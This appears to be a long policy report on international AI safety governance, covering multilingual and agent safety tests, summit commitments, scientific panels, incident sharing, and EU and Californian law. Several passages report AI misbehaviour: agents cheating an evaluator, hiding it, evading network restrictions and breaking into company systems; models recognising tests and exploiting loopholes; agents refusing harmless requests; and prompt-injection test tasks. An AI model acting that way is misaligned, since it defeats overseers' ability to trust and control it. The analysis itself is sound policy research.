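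Most disagreements arose when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one example, a user asked whether they could do a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also gave practical advice. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

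These errors matter because automated grading is the only cheap way to check thousands of answers in dozens of languages. If a company relied on a grader that misjudged almost a fifth of the Japanese answers, and most of the mistakes were in the same direction, the errors could hide a gap between English and Japanese as large as the one the institutes measured. The company would then believe its Japanese safeguards were as good as its English ones.

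The Cantonese figure looks better than it should because Canada's institute translated only 148 of the 699 prompts into Cantonese and none of those about jailbreaking, the category that produced the most disagreement in every other language except English. The translators also wrote for readers in Hong Kong, while the graders applied the laws and customs familiar to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, a mismatch that better translation can't solve. As a result, some prompts that were meant to be dangerous no longer were.

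Vij and colleagues caution that they mostly ran each test once, had few human graders for most languages, and used only two models. But over 80 per cent of the differences they found between English and other languages came from what the models wrote rather than from inconsistent grading. Their basic finding, that a safeguard may work in one language and fail in another, is therefore fairly well supported for those two models.

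### A joint test of AI agents

The third exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. An agent's mistake can do damage directly, because the agent itself might send money or leak a password. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, first appeared in July 2025. The participants were again eight countries and the EU, without the United States. Britain's institute led the work on cyberattacks, and Singapore's led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

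Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two models on fraud and leaks in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport, and an agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests in which the agent came across a hidden instruction to do something harmful, such as sending the user's money to a stranger. The rest were requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely, such as posting messages from a file in which one message contained a password.

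| | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | About 46% | About 23% |
| Lowest and highest pass rate by language | About 33% and 57% | About 14% and 35% |

These rates are far below the scores in the ten-language exercise, but an agent that failed a task had not necessarily behaved dangerously. Agents could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use their tools, and in English they failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks for these reasons. Low scores therefore partly reflect incompetence. That may be reassuring today, but the researchers couldn't tell how safely these agents would behave once they were more capable.

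Language had a less consistent effect than in the earlier exercise. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40 per cent, but this was due to the larger model, as the smaller one did no better in English. One of the models answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, so small gaps between languages mean little.

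The researchers used two automated graders this time. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The automated graders were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. In one task a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the automated graders classed the request as harmless.

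The translators also had to translate parts of the tools' code, and they sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which then stopped working. A few agents appeared to detect that their surroundings were simulated. One produced false personal data for an application while advising responsible use of such simulations. An agent that behaves badly because it treats its surroundings as simulated may behave better in real use, or its developer may be too quick to excuse the bad behaviour.

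The members contributed more than translations to this exercise. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them because suitable public tests were scarce. South Korea's team tested models of different sizes and found that the larger ones usually passed more often. France's team rewrote the instructions for the automated graders. A single institute with enough staff could have done any of this work, but it might not have thought of all of it.

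### From the joint tests to industry guidance

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that in February 2026 the Network's members published the practices they agreed on. They completed a fuller guide by their meeting in Seoul that July. It advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample of answers, and to question whether to automate grading at all. This advice fits what the institutes had learned from their joint tests, although good evaluators would have checked their graders anyway.

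The guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It is intended for independent evaluators, and much of it builds on an American document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

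The joint tests are more visibly connected to developers through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026 the Forum published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing models in many languages for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The brief cites the ten-language exercise, including the large disagreements in Japanese and Telugu. It gives more specific advice than the Network does, recommending that companies check automated graders separately for each language before relying on them.

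This is a documented path from the Network to the industry, and it is fairly convincing because the recommendation matches the finding. But a brief from an association is only advice. The next step would be for a company to write the recommendation into its testing policy. The Forum also had other sources, including a study of safety in many languages from October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit, so researchers knew about the problem before any government summit took place.

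The Forum acknowledges in its brief that companies rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that public tests for the most severe risks are mostly in English. Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Since nobody can test them all in depth, the Forum suggests full testing in a few priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum standard for the rest. It also recommends covering more languages when testing for jailbreaks, because attackers can choose whichever language works best.

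### The New Delhi promises

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to address the same problem. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists eleven signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The list includes no Chinese companies, nor does it include Mistral, whose model the Network had tested.

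One of the companies' two promises was that by the next summit they would publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems. This data may be useful to economists, but it has little to do with safety. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such data in 2025, so the promise required little change from them.

The companies' other promise was to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures, particularly in the Global South. This one could make AI safer, because a company that tests its safeguards in Telugu can find and repair the ones that fail. But the companies may mainly test whether a model is useful in Telugu, rather than whether its safeguards work. A model that speaks a language better can also explain a dangerous procedure in it more clearly.

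The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that the official outcome included none of these topics.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the promise on languages a massive step forward and gave much of the credit to years of work by researchers and campaigners. They also feared it would turn into box-checking. In their example, a medical test translated from English into an Indian language might contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a model could pass it while giving Indian patients bad advice. They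 wanted local experts to help write the tests and companies to publish the results.

There is little public evidence of what the signatories have done since. They agreed to report through existing channels, such as the G7's Hiroshima process reporting framework, but none seems to have published an account of its progress on languages. The Forum's brief is the most relevant follow-up so far, and cites the New Delhi promise as recognition of the problem. Anthropic used the summit to announce tests with three Indian organisations, and Cohere released models that cover more than 70 languages. Both companies had evidently begun this work before they signed.

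The companies still have until the Geneva summit in June 2027 to publish their usage data, so it is too early to say they have broken that promise. The promise on languages will be harder to judge. It sets no minimum number of languages or minimum level of safety, so a company could truthfully claim to have kept it after adding one test.

### What more countries add

One objection to the joint exercises is that they did not test the leading models. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and its results are not a sound basis for estimating how safe a frontier model is in Swahili today. Open-weight models are still worth testing, because anyone can run them without the developer's supervision and they are not always far behind the leading models. UK AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading models by six to ten months in cyber abilities, and that the gap later narrowed. It now expects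 that they could match the cyber abilities of the latest OpenAI models in 2027. The Forum also cites research from May 2026 on why safeguards still get worse outside English, so the problem has continued since the two models were tested.

A company could also hire translators without any summit, and this objection is hard to answer for ordinary harms. The Network tested models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu without China, Iran or India as members. Canada's institute had a native speaker help edit machine translations of the Cantonese prompts, which any large developer could afford to do. Singapore's media and technology regulator has recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in AI models, also without needing an international declaration.

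Governments can contribute more when the tests are dangerous. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may contain information that would help an attacker, and export laws can restrict who may see it. The tester needs to know both the chemistry and the language of the test, and someone has to vouch for them. The Forum argues that safety institutes are natural partners for this work because they can bring such experts together and provide secure facilities. This argument is about what institutes could do, however, and the ten-language exercise has not covered such weapons so far.

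Very few governments can test a model before its release. If Kenya's institute finds a weakness in an open-weight model after release, the developer can fix it only in the next version. Developers have good reason not to give every government early access, particularly to versions with the safeguards removed. If each government with a copy had a 0.5 per cent chance of letting it leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1 per cent with two governments and about 36 per cent with 90.

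More countries could contribute to testing without receiving a copy of the model. Kenya's experts could send their fraud tasks to AISI, which could run them on an unreleased model and pass any failures to the developer. Britain took part in both the ten-language exercise and the agent exercise, so it already has the prompts and the working relationships. Neither AISI nor the developers appear to have published a case where another member's test led to a change before release. The American institute, which has agreements with five leading developers, did not take part in either exercise.

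## Scientific reports and the sharing of incidents

Most governments cannot test a model before its release, but they can learn what the tests found from a report. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned one such report, and the UN General Assembly later created a scientific panel to write another. Governments have also tried to collect accounts of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

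### How shared information could help

An official who thinks loss of control over AI is science fiction won't ask developers how they prevent it. A report reviewed by experts from many countries may change that official's mind, and it gives regulators common names for the risks. Without common names, regulators' incident figures are hard to compare. If one country counts every break-in by an AI agent as an incident and another counts only those that injure someone, nobody can tell from the totals whether the problem is growing.

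Sharing can also reveal a problem sooner. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from September 2026, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern. As an illustration, suppose that ten developers each experience a certain failure once every two years on average, and that people recognise a pattern only after three cases in the same year. If the cases are independent and λ is the average number per year, then:

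Chance of at least three cases = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

| Who compares cases | Average cases per year | Chance of seeing at least three |
|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 0.5 | about 1% |
| Five developers together | 2.5 | about 46% |
| All ten together | 5 | about 88% |

If all ten keep their cases to themselves, the chance that any of them notices the pattern is only about 13 per cent.

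The improvement comes entirely from members with cases to report. Failures during training happen inside a few companies, so sharing reports among developers would cover most of them. But fraud and bad medical advice happen wherever people use a model, and a country with no developer may have cases that nobody else has seen.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and more than 30 people write the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations.

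The advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The 29 are the countries that met at Bletchley, minus the United States and plus Mexico and New Zealand. The summits' growth to 90 endorsing countries has therefore hardly changed the panel's membership. The American government has no nominee on the panel, but researchers at Stanford, MIT and other American universities helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. China nominated an adviser, but none of the 18 industry reviewers was a Chinese company.

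Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 several developers had added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But testing had become less reliable because models more often recognised that they were in a test, or exploited loopholes in it, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Most risk management was still voluntary. In a foreword, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and regretted that few of them had quantitative benchmarks.

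Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. An annual report eases this problem only a little, because its findings go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, the UN panel cited research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would be doing tasks three to eight times as long by the next edition.

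### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, from 37 countries.

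The General Assembly usually tries to make such appointments without a vote, but the United States requested one, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate, quoted in the Inquirer, refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Two Americans still joined the panel, as did two Chinese members.

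Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members wrote their preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They found that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. The panel also drew attention to failures outside frontier AI. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Other researchers had already published that example, but the panel brought it to governments that might never have read their paper.

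The General Assembly had asked for reports relevant to policy that did not prescribe it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because this would politicise the panel's evidence. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to accept the same facts. However, a minister who learns from the report that developers control the test data still has to decide whether to require outside testing. The panel did come close to giving advice when it called a UN platform for talks between governments, developers and scientists "one promising option".

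### Doubts about the panel's independence

The day after the Geneva Dialogue ended, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. It also had not published its members' financial and professional interests, as the European Medicines Agency, for example, does in a searchable database. In their own paper, the researchers disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

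The critics asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do at the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel had already stated in its FAQ that the UN does not review or approve its findings, and it repeated this in September. Members must also disclose conflicts of interest, but the critics wanted the public to see those disclosures, and the panel does not appear to have published them or replied to the criticism directly. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that one member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, but readers can't as easily find out whether any members hold shares in an AI company.

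Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had obscured its disagreements. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet readers can't tell which of the 40 experts disputed what. The panel did list questions that the evidence can't settle, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic, but listing shared uncertainties doesn't show where members disagree.

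Their remaining objection is that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of themselves, then took much of its evidence on AI's abilities from developers and groups close to them. This problem is harder to fix. Better rules on conflicts of interest would not improve the evidence, because the panel's job is to review existing research and it has no power to demand records from a company.

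### The panel's first incident

The brief of September 2026 shows what such a body can do after an incident. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

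The AI panel published its account within about two months of these events. A climate assessment takes six or seven years, but the climate panel's drafts go through far more review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the AI panel's briefs receive even less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. That is a reasonable trade-off for an early warning, as long as readers know they are getting one.

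In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio argued that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that OpenAI's agents had done what the company built them to do. In their view, the panel treated a company's poor security as a mystery about its model, which drew attention away from legal liability.

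Both explanations could be true. The panel accepted that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, and an agent can pursue an unintended goal on a poorly secured network. The emphasis still matters because the panel's explanation is a reason to change how companies train agents, while its critics' explanation is a reason to make companies pay for the damage.

Outsiders lack the evidence to say how much each cause contributed. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI had engaged METR, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that METR's review was meant to be brief and limited to specific questions, not a full search for root causes. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, named aviation as a field that has learned from incident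 reports, but aviation investigators can usually obtain the flight recorder without depending on the airline to volunteer it.

### Whether anyone has acted on the reports

No developer is known to have changed a model because of either report. The added protections that Bengio and colleagues describe followed the companies' own tests. There is some second-hand evidence that lawmakers have used the safety report, from Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July 2026 meeting of experts who spoke anonymously.

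Some participants said that the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and are driving work there to track those risks. The summary does not identify the law or quote a clause. Even a matching clause would be weak evidence that the report influenced the law, since "misuse" and "malfunction" are ordinary words that Chinese officials could have chosen independently. The evidence would be stronger if the three categories first appeared together after January 2025, when the report's first edition came out, or if the drafters cited the report. The report could plausibly have reached the drafters through the adviser China nominates to it.

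The same summary makes a more specific claim about California, that the state's rules on reporting AI incidents cover four categories of risk and draw on both the safety report and California's own report on frontier AI. This is plausible, because the first edition of the safety report appeared about a year before developers had to comply with the law. However, the state's own report is the more obvious source, and lawmakers did not simply copy the safety report's three categories, since they settled on four. If the safety report did influence the rules, that was valuable, because Californian law applies to several leading developers. But nothing suggests that the rules would have been different if ten countries had nominated advisers instead of 29.

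Participants also thought that international forums were increasingly concerned about the same risks, partly because the two reports agreed. Some thought the UN panel's report had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. In time, this might change what governments ask of developers.

The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because a mistake in one could easily reappear in the other. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the panel. The panel also cites the safety report, including for the evidence dilemma.

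### Reporting across borders

Companies can report their practices or their incidents. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, developers voluntarily use a common framework to report how they manage their systems' risks. These reports make companies easier to compare, but they have the same weakness as safety frameworks, in that each company describes itself. Incident reports are harder to make flattering because they start from something that went wrong.

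The G7 updated the Hiroshima framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of its digital ministers. The new version uses more data sources, and its supporters are encouraging wider use of the OECD's incident taxonomy, a common set of categories for describing incidents. Political support for the framework is less certain. When the G7 leaders met at Évian a month later, they discussed sharing information about incidents, but Tanner and colleagues found no mention of the Hiroshima process in the texts the leaders adopted.

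A shared taxonomy of incidents is one of the few parts of this work that benefits from every new participant, because each country that adopts it can add its cases to everyone else's. Sharing definitions also reveals no secrets. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain databases of AI incidents, but these can include only incidents that someone has disclosed.

Laws may do more than forums to settle what counts as an AI incident. California and New York have coordinated their definitions, and the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. If the American states and the EU choose different definitions, a developer could have to report a failure in one place but not the other. A country that only endorses the OECD's taxonomy has little influence over which definitions these laws use.

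### Why the most useful information stays secret

A warning that AI agents can escape a test network is useful, but engineers need to know exactly how the agents got out to prevent it. Those details would also help attackers, and companies have other reasons to keep them private, because they may reveal a valuable technique to competitors or a mistake to a court. After the Hugging Face breach, a group of American state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and a congressional subcommittee asked it for a briefing. These are sensible responses, but they may make other companies more careful about what they disclose voluntarily.

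Governments withhold information for similar reasons. In June 2026 the United States created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", along with a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access before release. It is very unlikely to share classified findings with the UN panel, whose creation it opposed. The panel also has to leave out military AI, and it treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where this concerns the military. It therefore cannot use some of the most important evidence about severe misuse.

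Incident reports, like copies of an unreleased model, are more likely to leak from a larger group, and that affects whether a company will share them at all. Suppose a company would gain $5 million from joining a group that shares detailed incident reports, and would lose $50 million if its own report leaked. Each of the *n* recipients has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. Then:

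Expected loss = $50 million × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Does sharing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 4% | $2 million | Yes |
| 10 | about 10% | $4.8 million | Barely |
| 40 | about 33% | $17 million | No |
| 193 | about 86% | $43 million | No |

The amounts are invented, and a real company's gain would depend on who else joined. A developer that has had incidents of its own can contribute reports whose value may outweigh the added risk of a leak. A member that only reads other people's reports adds to that risk without contributing anything.

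Sharing more detail with some groups than with others would avoid part of this conflict. Participants at the July meeting suggested separating what companies should publish from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. The few organisations able to fix a flaw could receive the details, and everyone else could receive a description of the danger and how to guard against it.

People outside the small group would then have to trust its conclusions. If two governments and five American companies announced that a model was too dangerous to release abroad, officials in Nairobi or Brasília might reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Experts from many countries could make the warning more credible, but only if some of them had seen the evidence behind it.

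Broad participation need not weaken a report the way it can weaken a declaration. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Neither AI report requires such agreement, because no government has to approve the text. Governments approve the climate panel's summary line by line, which gives each of them a chance to water it down but also makes it hard to disown later. The United States has approved nothing in either AI report, so it can ignore both without contradicting itself.

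## Standards, laws and national agreements

The European Union and California now both require the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks much like the ones companies promised at the Seoul summit. Laws that carry fines are harder to escape than scientific reports, which ministers can ignore, or companies' own frameworks, which the companies can rewrite. If the summit shaped those laws, it may have changed more through legislators than through the companies that signed.

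### From promises to law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Its wording is deliberately broad, so the EU's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the writing of a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the part on safety and security. Developers can decline to sign the Code, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the Act. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, as Prović explains in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). The European Commission has been able to impose them on these developers since 2 August 2026.

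The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a company that breaks the law, or fails to follow its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

| Promise at Seoul | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
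|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy; publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Publish the framework and follow it |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Define measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds |
| Assess models before release | Complete a full assessment before release and lighter tests throughout the model's life | Publish summaries of assessments by the time of release |
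| Stop if the risk stays too high | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No equivalent duty |
| Give staff responsibility and resources | Assign responsibility from the board downwards and fund the work | Describe internal governance |
| Explain the part outsiders play | Use independent evaluators or justify not doing so | Describe the use of outside assessors and report how far they took part |

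The most important difference is when a developer must hold back a model. Under the Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk. California requires a company to do so only if the company's own framework does, and the company can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026, without breaking this rule. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's RAISE Act, which, as passed by legislators, prohibited companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

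The fines differ just as much. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe the EU up to $600 million, while a single fine in California can be at most $1 million.

### Whether legislators borrowed from the summits

The strongest evidence that Seoul influenced the EU Code is the wording of an early draft. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. Six months later, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked developers to define at least one level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The drafters more likely borrowed this pairing of adjective and condition than chose it independently. In the final Code, developers decide instead whether a risk is "acceptable".

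The AI Act also instructed the drafters to take account of international approaches, which they understood to include the standards and metrics of safety institutes. The final Code names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of a statement at the Seoul summit. If the AI Office endorses the Network as a source, companies that signed the Code must consider the Network's warnings when they list a model's risks. The Network would then have a legal route to developers, which it has otherwise lacked.

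Seoul was only one influence among several. Prović, who is well informed but not impartial because she works at the AI Office, groups the Seoul commitments with the G7's Hiroshima process and British and American guidance, and says the Code mainly adds legal weight to ideas they all share. The Act's underlying duties can't have come from Seoul, because the European Parliament approved them in March 2024, two months before the summit. Individuals may also have carried ideas from the summits to the Code. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired the Code's working group on technical safeguards while leading the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

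The case that the Seoul summit influenced legislation is weaker in California. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had already proposed regulating frontier developers in February 2024, before the summit. That bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols, shutdown mechanisms and outside audits. The governor vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Wiener's office presented the new bill as a way to "codify" safety practices that several Californian developers had designed for themselves.

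The Seoul summit may still have made the law easier to pass. The bill's sponsors argued that it required little of large companies compared with what they already did voluntarily. That argument became more persuasive when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in the month of the Seoul deadline. Legislators also argued that mandatory rules were needed because voluntary reporting was patchy. The Seoul promise was public and had a deadline, which made gaps easier to see, so even the companies that broke it may have helped the case for a law.

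The International AI Safety Report's influence is easier to trace. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarized for legislators the report's three categories of risk and its "evidence dilemma". The law's own findings mention dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the report's three categories. These documents are much better evidence than the anonymous remarks about California at the experts' meeting in July 2026, but they show only that the report helped explain why a law was needed, not that it supplied the law's duties.

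Bargaining in Sacramento determined much of the rest. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. More signatories on a summit declaration would have done little to change these decisions.

Neither law seems to owe much to broad participation in the Seoul summit. California's legislators copied the practices of a few American companies, and a meeting of those companies alone could have produced the phrase that reappeared in the EU's rules.

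### How one market's rule can protect people elsewhere

Lawyers call the spread of European rules through trade the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in the EU has to meet EU rules, and may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to make a second version.

Whether an EU safety requirement also protects users elsewhere depends on the safeguard. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million per model, however many countries the model is sold in. Once the EU requires the test, users everywhere can benefit at no extra cost, because retraining the model to fix a fault fixes it for all of them. A filter that screens each conversation, however, costs money wherever it runs. If running it outside Europe would cost $20 million a year, and maintaining two versions only $5 million, the developer has a reason to switch it off outside Europe.

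A developer can also delay releasing a model in Europe, or never release it there. Prović mentions companies' threats to delay European releases as one of the pressures on the AI Office. The EU's influence is therefore greatest over companies that depend on European customers, and much smaller over a laboratory that gives its model away.

California has power over AI developers because of its market and because several leading developers have their headquarters there. SB 53 covers even models that they use internally and may never sell. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

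The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. These 22 include nine of the 20 Seoul signatories, among them IBM and Mistral AI. As of December 2025, neither IBM nor Mistral AI had published the framework it promised at Seoul. If their models are capable enough for the safety chapter to apply, European law may lead them to produce the frameworks they promised. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul have not signed the Code, but the EU AI Act still applies to them if they put a sufficiently capable model on the European market.

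The number of developers the Act covers is also uncertain. Prović reports that the Code's drafters expected the strictest rules to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at a time. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is capable enough for those rules, and about 33 models had passed that mark by mid-2025. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would make leading companies' practices safer. Fines have been possible for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether that prediction was right.

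### How a technical standard reaches a developer

Laws often leave the details to technical standards, which are published specifications for how to make, test or manage something. A standard usually develops in four steps:

1. A member of a standards body proposes a topic, and a committee agrees to work on it.
2. Experts from companies, governments and universities submit text, which an editor combines into a draft.
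3. Members comment on the draft, sometimes along with the public, and the committee revises it.
4. Members approve the text by consensus or by a vote, and the body publishes it.

Following a standard is normally voluntary, but others can make it hard to refuse. A health ministry can make meeting a certain standard a condition of its contracts for chatbots. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A regulator can still challenge the company, but has to overcome that presumption. Banks and foreign buyers may also ask for proof that a product meets a standard. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, told Stokel-Walker that standards bring credibility and access to markets, and make a company "more bankable".

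SB 53 adds milder pressure by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but it does not prescribe any particular standard.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released their first draft standard for the AI Act for public comment in October 2025. The draft, prEN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to keep its products in line with the law. It is for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not specifically for frontier developers. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The Code's drafters intended it to serve for general-purpose models until harmonised standards exist. They wrote it in 11 months, whereas a European standard can take years.

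### Who writes a global standard

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, in March 2025. Its backers call it the first such international standard and are now building a testing system around it. A common benchmark makes models easier to compare. Its value for safety depends on what the tests measure, because a model can score well in mathematics or translation and still help someone make a weapon. No leading developer is known to have changed a model because of this standard.

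Chinese organisations are prominent in this work. In July 2026 the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks from around the world. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI, which includes robots. Another ITU group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, has the support of Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments. According to Stokel-Walker, Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the American company Broadcom who chairs an ITU study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said his Chinese colleagues had planned and organised themselves.

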